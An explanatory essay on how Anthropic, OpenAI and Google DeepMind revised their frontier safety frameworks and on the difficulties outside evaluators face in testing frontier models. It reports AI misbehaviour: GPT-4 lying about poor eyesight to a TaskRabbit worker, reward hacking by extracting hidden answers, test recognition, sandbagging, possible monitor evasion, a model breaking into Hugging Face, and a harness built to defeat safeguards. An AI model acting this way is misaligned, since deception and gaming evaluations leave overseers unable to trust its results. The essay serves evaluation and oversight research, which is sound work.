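Anthropic applied this rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. In internal tests, the model had advised novices on making biological weapons better than earlier models had. Anthropic could therefore no longer clearly rule out that the model needed the safeguards, though it had not established that it did. The company called the step precautionary and provisional, and kept the option of returning to ASL-2 if further tests allowed it. Under the same rule, the model in the earlier invented example would have received its extra safeguards after the first score, because the margin of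 error extended past the limit.

A precaution like this is easiest when the safeguards already exist. Anthropic had spent months preparing for ASL-3 and said it had ruled out any need for ASL-4, so it could go ahead with the release.

The release also drew attention to the promise that Anthropic had dropped in March. In 2023 the company had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, so that it would not be deciding the next level's requirements while a finished model awaited release. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published on the day of the release, pointed out that Anthropic still had not fully defined ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that it did have capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the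 original promise had also covered the warning tests, which were still missing.

Anthropic also rejected the suggestion that it could change the policy at any time, citing its formal approval process. But Obsolete noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which plays a part in that process, was behind schedule in appointing directors. TIME had reported that the trust would appoint three of five directors by November 2024. Six months after that date, Anthropic's website listed only four directors in total.

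Anthropic was open about dropping the promise, at least to readers of the marked-up policy. Its reason, that thresholds don't come in neat groups, is less convincing. That would be a reason not to define "ASL-4" as a package, but the company could still have written a separate warning test for each threshold.

### Version 3 and the end of the promise to stop alone

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards would keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026. For each threshold, it now publishes what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, alongside its recommendations for all developers. It says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

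The gap between Anthropic's plan for itself and its recommendations for the industry is widest for models that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that the model would not significantly help even a team backed by a leading state cause a catastrophe, whether the team used the model or stole it. The argument should also cover the developer's own insiders, up to the chief executive. Anthropic's own plan is mostly a list of tasks: ambitious security research, logs of all critical development activity, systematic checks on the model's behaviour, and better attacks on its own safeguards. An evaluator can confirm that Anthropic did this work, but the company could do all of it and still not meet the standard it recommends.

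Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses development to build protections while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research or influence anybody. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still makes some conditional promises. If it has a model that can automate AI research and a clear lead over everyone else, it will delay further work until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its rivals at that level can make strong safety arguments, it will match them, delaying if necessary. If one rival adopts a clearly better protection that Anthropic could easily copy, it will make a significant effort to match it, but does not promise to delay.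 These promises don't cover a close race in which some competitor has weak safeguards, which is the situation Anthropic's argument is about and probably the most likely one. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

This is hard to reconcile with what the companies agreed to in Seoul, which made no exception for careless rivals. The argument also assumes that the others would carry on and that a pause would not influence them. OpenAI slowed its training in August 2026 and paused again in September, so a leading developer can evidently stop alone for a few weeks, but this is little evidence about whether one could stop for a year.

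The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, was harsher in its graded comparison, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its reviewers described a "moving goalpost" across the industry, and the institute urged Anthropic to restore its commitment to pause. GovAI was more favourable about the new documents that came with version 3. It thought they would make the company more transparent, though the documents still rely largely on what Anthropic reports about itself.

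One of these is the risk report, which is due every three to six months and is not tied to a particular release. Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version has serious redactions. The company's leaders decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the trust can each decide that the redactions are serious enough. Since April 2026 the trust can also request a review when these conditions are not met, and must approve the choice of reviewer.

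The other new document is a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which Anthropic distinguishes from hard commitments. The company says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it is failing to reach it. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, one goal was to build an internal method for finding ways past its biological and chemical weapons filters. The method had to find at least as much as all the outsiders in the company's bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for such discoveries. Anthropic set this goal in February 2026 with a deadline of January 2027, and announced in October that it had met it with an automated system. The goal was specific enough that a failure would have been visible, although Anthropic itself judged whether it had succeeded.

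Version 3 also has no threshold for cyberattacks, the danger that led OpenAI to slow the release of Astra in August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's own Mythos model had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers.

Anthropic issued four more versions by July 2026, so it issued more versions in five months than in the previous two and a half years. Some of the changes made the policy stricter. In February, the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons referred to damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The May revision lowered this to damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse. It also redefined the relevant ability as doing work that would otherwise require a well-funded team to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists.

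### OpenAI: a clause about rivals, then a rewrite

OpenAI made its first large revision to the *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. It reduced its four risk levels to two, High and Critical, and stopped tracking persuasion, which it said it would handle through its usage policies. The revised framework requires sufficient safeguards before a High model is released. A Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. OpenAI also introduced Safeguards Reports, in which staff describe the protections and how they checked them.

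The most disputed addition, covered at the time by the AI news site The Decoder, allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that real-world risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, determine that it would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are more specific than anything Anthropic later wrote about a race with a careless rival, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them.

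The framework faced its hardest test in the summer of 2026. In July an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, then still in development, might have Critical hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company slowed Astra's release because it could not rule this out. Anthropic had reasoned the same way about Claude Opus 4, but OpenAI's safeguards were not ready, which made precaution much more disruptive.

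OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) described a two-week pause in some training and a longer hold on the company's largest planned run. OpenAI had previously monitored only the training and internal use it considered riskiest. It began to require monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), all evaluations in which its stronger models used tools, and any use of Astra with tools. It estimated that monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

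OpenAI also announced that it would revise the framework. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, much of the text dated from 2023, and the company's models were approaching or crossing thresholds first outlined in it. Parts of the replacement appeared over the autumn. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for the documentation the company thinks developers should need before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A framework to codify those guidelines was still in progress. By November, a model had to pass one safety review before moving from research to use by staff and another before release to customers, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

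OpenAI changed its practice first and its written standard afterwards. That order is sensible in an emergency, and the changes mostly made the rules stricter. But it is awkward for evaluators, because for several months the published framework did not fully describe the rules the company was following.

On 30 November OpenAI proposed thresholds for the whole industry, which developers could move as safeguards improved. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first would concern whether a developer can reliably monitor its model, and that the company suggested perplexity as one of the shared measures. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that on average gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of about 10. Perplexity depends less on elicitation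 than results on hacking tasks do. But developers can compare scores only if they use the same text and split it into pieces the same way, and the scores don't show what a model can do with its knowledge. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, which is close to Anthropic's argument for version 3.

### Google DeepMind: wider coverage, softer commitments

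Google DeepMind had moved towards the same position a year before Anthropic. In its first framework, it wrote that if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready, it would pause development or release, or add measures to keep the model from reaching the critical level unprotected. Its second version, published in February 2025, recommended security levels for each threshold. The company described some of these protections as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do society little good if only one company adopted them. It added that whether it followed the framework might depend on what other developers did.

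The third version, published in September 2025, added a threshold for models that could manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. It also covered models that might interfere with their operators' ability to shut them down, and extended safety reviews to some models that only the company's own staff use. The Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind for this wider coverage, but says the company has weakened its commitment to pausing and asks it to reverse that change. The institute adds that outsiders still cannot tell who inside the company could stop a release without top executives' agreement.

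### Telling learning from loosening

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that companies had weakened some commitments without clear justification. They argue that without a change log, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is adapting its commitments or retreating from them. But a company can write a plausible reason in the log for almost any change, so it helps to have some checks that don't depend on how convincing the reason sounds.

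The timing of a change is the easiest thing to establish. If a company moves a threshold before anyone has tested the next model, it cannot have fitted the threshold to the result. A later change may still be honest, since people learn from awkward results, but the company should then have evidence that outsiders can examine, such as measurements, incidents or published research. Improving a test needs much less justification than changing a threshold or accepting more risk. Someone with no stake in the release should also have seen the change before it took effect.

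Anthropic's revision of May 2025, the last in the table, does poorly. The company narrowed the ASL-3 security requirement on 14 May, eight days before releasing the first model that had to meet it. It changed a criterion, the required safeguard, and supported the change with an argument instead of data. It argued that the biological danger comes from many people using an unguarded model, that this is more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft, and that few employees could steal the model anyway. But a single insider who stole the weights could publish them, which would let anyone use the model unguarded. The change log records no outside review beforehand. Anthropic may have believed its argument, but the timing is also consistent with the company being unable to meet the old requirement by the release date, and outsiders cannot rule that out.

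The July 2026 revision is harder to judge. It concerned the automated research threshold, which a model crosses if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress has doubled in speed, so that two years of progress happen in one, and automation is a plausible cause. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in that time.

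Earlier wording did not specify what baseline to compare the speed of progress with. Suppose progress without AI's help has slowed to half its historical rate, and AI doubles it. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI but no faster than it used to be. In July Anthropic decided that this does not count, because such a trend could simply continue at its old pace, and the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. The reasoning makes sense, but the change makes the threshold harder to cross. The same threshold determines when outside review is compulsory and when Anthropic's promises about rivals apply, so those became harder to trigger too.

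Anthropic put the change into effect on 8 July, a week before it took stock of its models for the next risk report. It cited issues that had come up in discussion but no data. It disclosed the change in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The July revision looks little better than the May 2025 one in its timing and evidence.

This case stands out because an outsider soon measured the quantity in question. METR spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic's July wording requires this comparison with the historical rate, though METR measured it with benchmark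 scores and not with effective compute. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought the threshold had already been crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious, finding it plausible that the July models had crossed the early-warning threshold but agreeing with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

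The July revision therefore did not put the threshold comfortably out of reach, which is some evidence that Anthropic was clarifying it rather than trying to avoid meeting it. Other researchers cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions as necessary to avoid helping others go faster and promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its own policy. Two weeks later, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy.

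### How outsiders score the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, looked for weakened commitments and also scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. They drew the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would reach 54%, so the immaturity of the science cannot fully explain the low scores.

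Companies have the most room to improve in governance, where the median score is 20% and a company that copied the best practices would score 75%. They can adopt internal audits and chief risk officers from banking without new research, yet seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. For analysing and evaluating risk, a company that combined the best practices would score only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it accepts, the quantity *r* in Koessler and colleagues' procedure. Stelling and colleagues argue that a stated tolerance lets outsiders see when a company later weakens its standards, and without one, outsiders have to use indirect checks like those above.

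The scores have limits, some of which the paper acknowledges. They describe what a company has written rather than what it does, mostly record whether a commitment exists rather than how good it is, and involve subjective judgement. The criteria also come from a model framework that one of the paper's authors helped write, so a company with a different approach to safety could lose marks for that alone.

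The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas. Overall, Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. For their safety frameworks alone, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The institute asked for thresholds that are measurable and, in Anthropic's case, quantitative.

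Each expert chose how to weight the evidence. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the panel disagreed. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had not published safety frameworks but still received a D- in that category, mainly because of the rules they face in China. In the separate information-sharing category, the institute gives companies credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a statement on superintelligence that it organised.

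Both projects rank Anthropic first but give it very different marks, 34% and a B-. They are not fully independent, because the institute's four indicators for frameworks have the same names as SaferAI's four categories. Both also became outdated quickly, because SaferAI graded Anthropic's policy before version 3, and the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before Anthropic revised the automated research threshold and OpenAI began its rewrite.

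## What outside tests could show, 2023 to 2026

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute graded what companies had written about their thresholds. Finding out whether a model has crossed a threshold requires testing it, and companies wrote the first frameworks on the assumption that tests would give a clear answer. In 2023 tests usually did, because models failed them by a wide margin.

### Early tests and agreements

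Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let a small team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, test early versions for autonomous replication, an ability that Anthropic later made a threshold. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, led the team. The team, now called METR, announced in September 2023 that it would become independent, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

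The testers let GPT-4 run code and tested it on steps a model would need to copy itself, such as installing a language model on a new server. In one exercise, the model asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps automated programs out of websites. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it had poor eyesight. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 nevertheless called the model ineffective at replicating itself. The testers could not give the model extra training for these tasks and never tested the version that OpenAI released. Either gap could have hidden some ability, but probably not enough to matter, because the model fell so far short of replicating itself.

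Governments began testing soon afterwards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in June 2024, and shared the results with its American counterpart. That August, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the American institute. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* describes the agreements as the first of their kind. They gave the American institute access to major new models before and after release, but neither institute could block a release.

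In October 2024 the AI Security Institute wrote that the science was too young for an outside evaluator to certify a system as safe. It eventually wanted to attach a set of tests to each capability threshold and define in advance which results would count as crossing it. In the meantime it tested in tiers, starting with automated tests that took a few days. Only a worrying or surprising result led to one or two weeks of manual work, and then to several weeks of expert attacks and studies with human volunteers. This saves effort, but if the automated tests miss a danger, the slower tests are not run. The institute listed this as an open problem.

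It also wrote and approved its methods and a draft of its report before it received a model, so that staff would not have to design tests in a hurry or after seeing results. It asked companies for a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests, a way to switch off other safeguards, and permission to train the model further. Developers have since granted some of this. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside testers of GPT-5 used versions with and without safeguards, and that some could read the model's reasoning. Evaluators still complain that they get too little time, and even those with good access have found their results harder to interpret.

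### Scores depend on the budget

A model working on a task reads and writes text in small pieces called tokens, and evaluators limit how many it may use, mainly to save money. The limit used to make little difference because models got stuck early and more tokens didn't help. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, dates the change to November 2025. Models released since then could make use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed. When AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens, these models solved about another 8% of its hacking tasks.

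The institute saw a larger effect in its cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must break into step by step. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and that performance was still rising at the largest budget. The result at 100 million tokens is therefore a lower bound on what the models could do.

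Success in AISI's hacking tests rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, each adding roughly 5.4 points. If a framework set its threshold at 20%, this model would cross it at about 14 million tokens. An evaluator would therefore report the model as below the threshold after stopping at 10 million tokens, but above it after stopping at 20 million.

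Larger token budgets raise scores much more on some tests than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, and added AISI's existing results from two hacking tests. On difficult mathematics problems, going from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million raised scores by an average of 12 points, but this figure is rough because there were only 12 problems and results differed widely between models. On a medical benchmark, going from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added 0.3 points. On 71 hacking tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

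An evaluator therefore has to check whether the score has levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues subtract the score at half the budget from the score at the full budget, then divide by log₁₀(2), or about 0.3. This gives the number of points that a tenfold larger budget would add if the score kept rising at the same rate. They call growth weak if the result is below 1. A model that scores 40% with 25 million tokens and 43% with 50 million is gaining about 10 points per tenfold increase, so the test has not reached the model's limit.

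Scores also depend on how a test treats repeated answers. On a set of expert exam questions, McFadyen and colleagues found that letting a model answer repeatedly added 25 points if the testers told it whether each answer was right, and 9 points if they did not. A hacker usually knows whether a break-in has worked, so a realistic hacking test can include this feedback. Someone following a model's instructions for growing a virus may not learn of a mistake for weeks, so a test that gives feedback after every answer would exaggerate how much the model helps.

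Some forms of elicitation are beyond most outsiders. Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained copies of them to be as dangerous as it could, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. Few outside groups had the equipment to repeat this, so OpenAI asked outside groups to review its methods instead. It changed the procedure in response and published its reasons for rejecting some of their suggestions. The review was useful, but the reviewers had to rely on experiments that OpenAI had run.

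A threshold written as a percentage is incomplete without a budget, and the budget should come from the company's risk model. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. If a model succeeds in 5% of attempts at $10 each, an attacker pays about $200 per success, which almost any criminal could afford.

### Scores inflated by cheating

A model can also score too high by exploiting a flaw in the test, for example by finding the file that contains the answers. Evaluators call this reward hacking. It has done the most damage to METR's best-known measure, the time horizon.

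METR first estimates how long each of its software tasks takes a human expert. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, which can be written as

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *P*(*t*) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *k* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is *h*, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours, since models usually finish much faster than people.

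Success on a few long tasks can change *h* a lot, so it matters whether those successes were legitimate. OpenAI's playbook gives GPT-5.4 as an example. METR first calculated a horizon of about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers examined the attempts and METR stopped counting those that exploited flaws.

The problem became too large for this kind of correction with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

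| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure probably understates the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

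METR still concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Seven months earlier, METR had relied more on the time horizon. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range that ended below 6 hours, and found that the model was a low-risk step beyond its predecessor. By the summer, the time horizon score could no longer support such a finding, and METR had to rely partly on evidence from the company it was assessing.

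The best way to count cheating depends on the danger being tested. A model that fakes its results could not replace a human researcher, so cheating should count as failure for a threshold on automated research. For a hacking threshold, breaking out of the test environment may be the skill that matters. Evaluators should choose a method before they see the results and also publish the estimates from the other methods. They also need to read the attempts, as METR does, using software to flag suspicious ones and several people to check them. METR suspects that the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so a report should include the instructions.

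### Models that recognise a test

A careful evaluator can often spot cheating in the record of what a model did. Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with, because a model that recognises a test may behave well during it. It may also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, which evaluators call sandbagging.

Researchers at Apollo Research and the MATS training programme collected 1,000 transcripts from 61datasets, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and asked models to tell them apart. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that the models were surprisingly good at it. In 2025 this ability began to affect conclusions about new models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely deceived anyone in Apollo's tests, but Apollo warned that it could not rule out that this was partly because the model recognised it was being tested (Fortune,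 2025).

Apollo later designed a test of GPT-5.5 around this problem. It told the model that a high score might lead the developer to remove some of its knowledge or cancel its release, which gave the model a reason to answer incorrectly. GPT-5.5 scored 100% in two versions of the test and 99.6% in a related one. But in 52% of the samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's reasoning that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with 0% of samples without the threat. These figures come from OpenAI, which supplied the model.

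The test therefore does not establish how GPT-5.5 would behave if it believed the threat was real. The other 48% of samples are somewhat reassuring, since with scores this high, nearly all of those answers must also have been correct. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, so GPT-5.5 may have been aware in some of those samples too.

Developers may be causing some of their models' awareness of being tested. In a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo said that in Claude Sonnet 4.5 this awareness seemed to come mostly from the training meant to make the model behave well. In an earlier experimental model, it seemed to come more from training meant to improve the model's abilities. That model sometimes wrote that it remembered a task, or that the task came from Redwood Research.

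OpenAI's monitoring detected misbehaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company disclosed it. METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. METR might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since training could have taught it to evade the monitors. An evaluator who only tests a model before release cannot tell whether it behaves better or hides its misbehaviour better. METR thinks that telling the difference requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

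Experts differ on how much evaluators can still learn. In an open statement quoted by NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that the field is losing the ability to test models that believe nobody is watching. Redwood's Alex Mallen told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of any long-term goal. These views are compatible, since Mallen's is about current models and Selsam's is about whether evaluators will be able to say the same of future ones.

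Standard-setters can at least ask evaluators to include a comparison condition, as Apollo did, and to publish, alongside the model's score, how often it showed awareness of being tested. Both require access to the model's reasoning. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo this access since GPT-5, but it is of limited use if models' written reasoning stops showing that awareness. In December 2026 AISI reported that the most advanced models were becoming harder to monitor.

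### The user's identity

Models may also react to the person they are working for. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, for instance, includes a logged-in user's email address in the text the model reads. In an August 2026 study for Transluce, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested whether this changes what models do.

Researchers invented or borrowed 280 identities, in four groups of 70: famous people in AI, many of them safety researchers; unknown people with the same employers; celebrities from other fields; and ordinary Americans. Under each identity, they gave Claude the same tasks, none of which depended on who was asking. Claude had to predict what it would do in an ethical dilemma, estimate whether it could solve a hard problem, grade another answer, and respond to requests that were close to harmful.

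With famous AI figures, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had predicted and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve the problem. It also graded answers 0.11 points lower out of 10 and more often reasoned before answering. Unknown employees of the same organisations had a similar but weaker effect. These averages are small, but some individuals made a much larger difference. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude was 5 points less confident that it would act as predicted and 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. It was 14 points more likely to treat such requests as suspicious when they came from the linguist Emily Bender.

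The team repeated part of the study on 24 models from six families, using Askell's name. Confidence fell in 22 of them, and the fall was statistically significant in 16. The effect therefore does not come from one company's training alone, though nobody has explained it. Older models often mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning (Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30% of cases), but the newest Claude and GPT models did so in fewer than 3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%. The team could read only summaries of some Claude models' reasoning, and these may omit such mentions.

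Zhong and colleagues found nothing clearly harmful in these shifts, and a change of one or two points would rarely alter a verdict. But a model could learn to be more careful with the people who check it. Many behaviour tests also use made-up names and companies, so they would miss a model that behaves differently with a real and powerful person. Evaluators could run the same test under several identities, some of them ordinary, and report what information the model had about the user, including the email address and folder names.

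Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, wants auditors to sample what models do when they do not detect a test. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on the study, objected in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that sampling ordinary use cannot reveal a problem before it happens. Steinhardt is right about severe harms, which evaluators need to anticipate. But samples of ordinary use would show whether a model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere, which is what evaluators currently find hardest to establish.

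### Leaked, faulty and exhausted tests

Contamination occurs when a test's questions or answers appear in a model's training data, or when the model can look them up during the test. OpenAI recommends using private or newly written tasks and checking whether a model can recite a task's details before solving it. Private tasks don't protect a test from a developer that trains on similar material. A forum post, *How to game the METR plot*, pointed out that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for new models, many of them hacking and machine-learning exercises. If a company trained a model heavily on such exercises, the model could solve one or two more and get a longer time horizon without becoming better at other long tasks. Companies have commercial reasons to train on these exercises anyway, and the post does not accuse them of aiming at METR's measure.

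Faulty tasks can raise or lower scores. A capable model fails if a file is missing or the scoring program contains an error, and a weak one passes if the answer has been left where the model can find it. METR (2026) reviewed its 170 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which together made up 40% of the suite. The problems included confusing instructions, easy ways to cheat, and mistakes in the scoring or in the estimates of how long a human would take. METR is among the most careful evaluators, so less-examined benchmarks are probably no better.

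A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it. Evaluators then know that a model can do the hardest tasks, but not how much more it can do. METR's enlarged task suite, introduced in January 2026, was almost saturated within weeks, according to its February progress report (METR 2026). By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. AISI likewise reported that no model could complete its expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025, and that a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts.

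Harder tests can still show differences between models. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, according to CAISI (2026), and the best American models completed 28.5, which is close to the maximum.

In November METR revised its suite again, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In one of the new tasks, models had to design an evaluation of AI for METR's staff to score, and the staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Tasks like this are closer to real research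 and harder to saturate. But a computer can't judge whether a research design is useful the way it can check whether a program works. People have to decide, and another group might score the same design differently.

### OpenAI's proposal for evaluation reports

In May 2026 OpenAI proposed that evaluators address these problems in how they report results. In each report, they would state the claim the test is meant to support, describe the tasks, and identify the system tested, including its tools, safeguards and harness (the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of its work). They would also give the elicitation methods and the budget in tokens, attempts, time and money. Finally, they would explain how they checked for reward hacking, refusals, contamination, faulty tasks and sandbagging, and how any cases they found affected the score.

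OpenAI distinguishes three kinds of claim. To measure what a model can do at its best, evaluators should use a harness and budget that match what a capable user could put together. To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. To show that safeguards hold, they need to test the strongest attack that a realistic opponent could mount. AISI's experts, for example, used OpenAI's programming agent Codex to build a harness that repeatedly applied one method of defeating GPT-5.5's safeguards, even after the model had blocked an attempt. A tester who only typed clever requests by hand might have concluded that the safeguards were sound.

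With this information, a reader can tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a small budget. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, published a month later, shows the benefit, since a reader who saw only "11.3 hours" would have been badly misled. However, the proposal gives evaluators no guidance on what to conclude when a check fails, and it explicitly leaves open how to test whether a model tends to misbehave. It predates the Transluce study and does not cover what the model knew about the user. Following the proposal is voluntary, and companies could withhold details for security or confidentiality reasons.

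OpenAI also has an interest in how outsiders test its models. It sends evaluators its own guidance on elicitation and asks them to run at least one baseline with Codex. This is a sensible minimum, because many customers use Codex and a cruder harness could make the model look weaker than it is. But evaluators should also go beyond the setup OpenAI recommends, because attackers will.

### Fixed and tailored setups

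If an evaluator uses the same tasks, harness and budget every time, a change in the score should reflect a change in the model. METR's measure has mostly worked this way, so people use it to track progress over several years. A setup tailored to each model is closer to what a determined attacker would do, but two tailored results may differ because one team was more skilful or had more time.

Fixed conditions can favour some models over others. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones did, so a small fixed budget limits newer models more and makes progress look slower than it is. They recommend comparing models over a wide range of budgets.

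The time horizon is also more reliable as a measure of trend than of level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a forum post, reanalysed METR's data to account for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. Forecasters can tolerate this, but a safety threshold depends on the level. If a company had to add safeguards once a model's horizon reached ten hours, a change in how METR averages its human testers' times could determine whether the model met that threshold.

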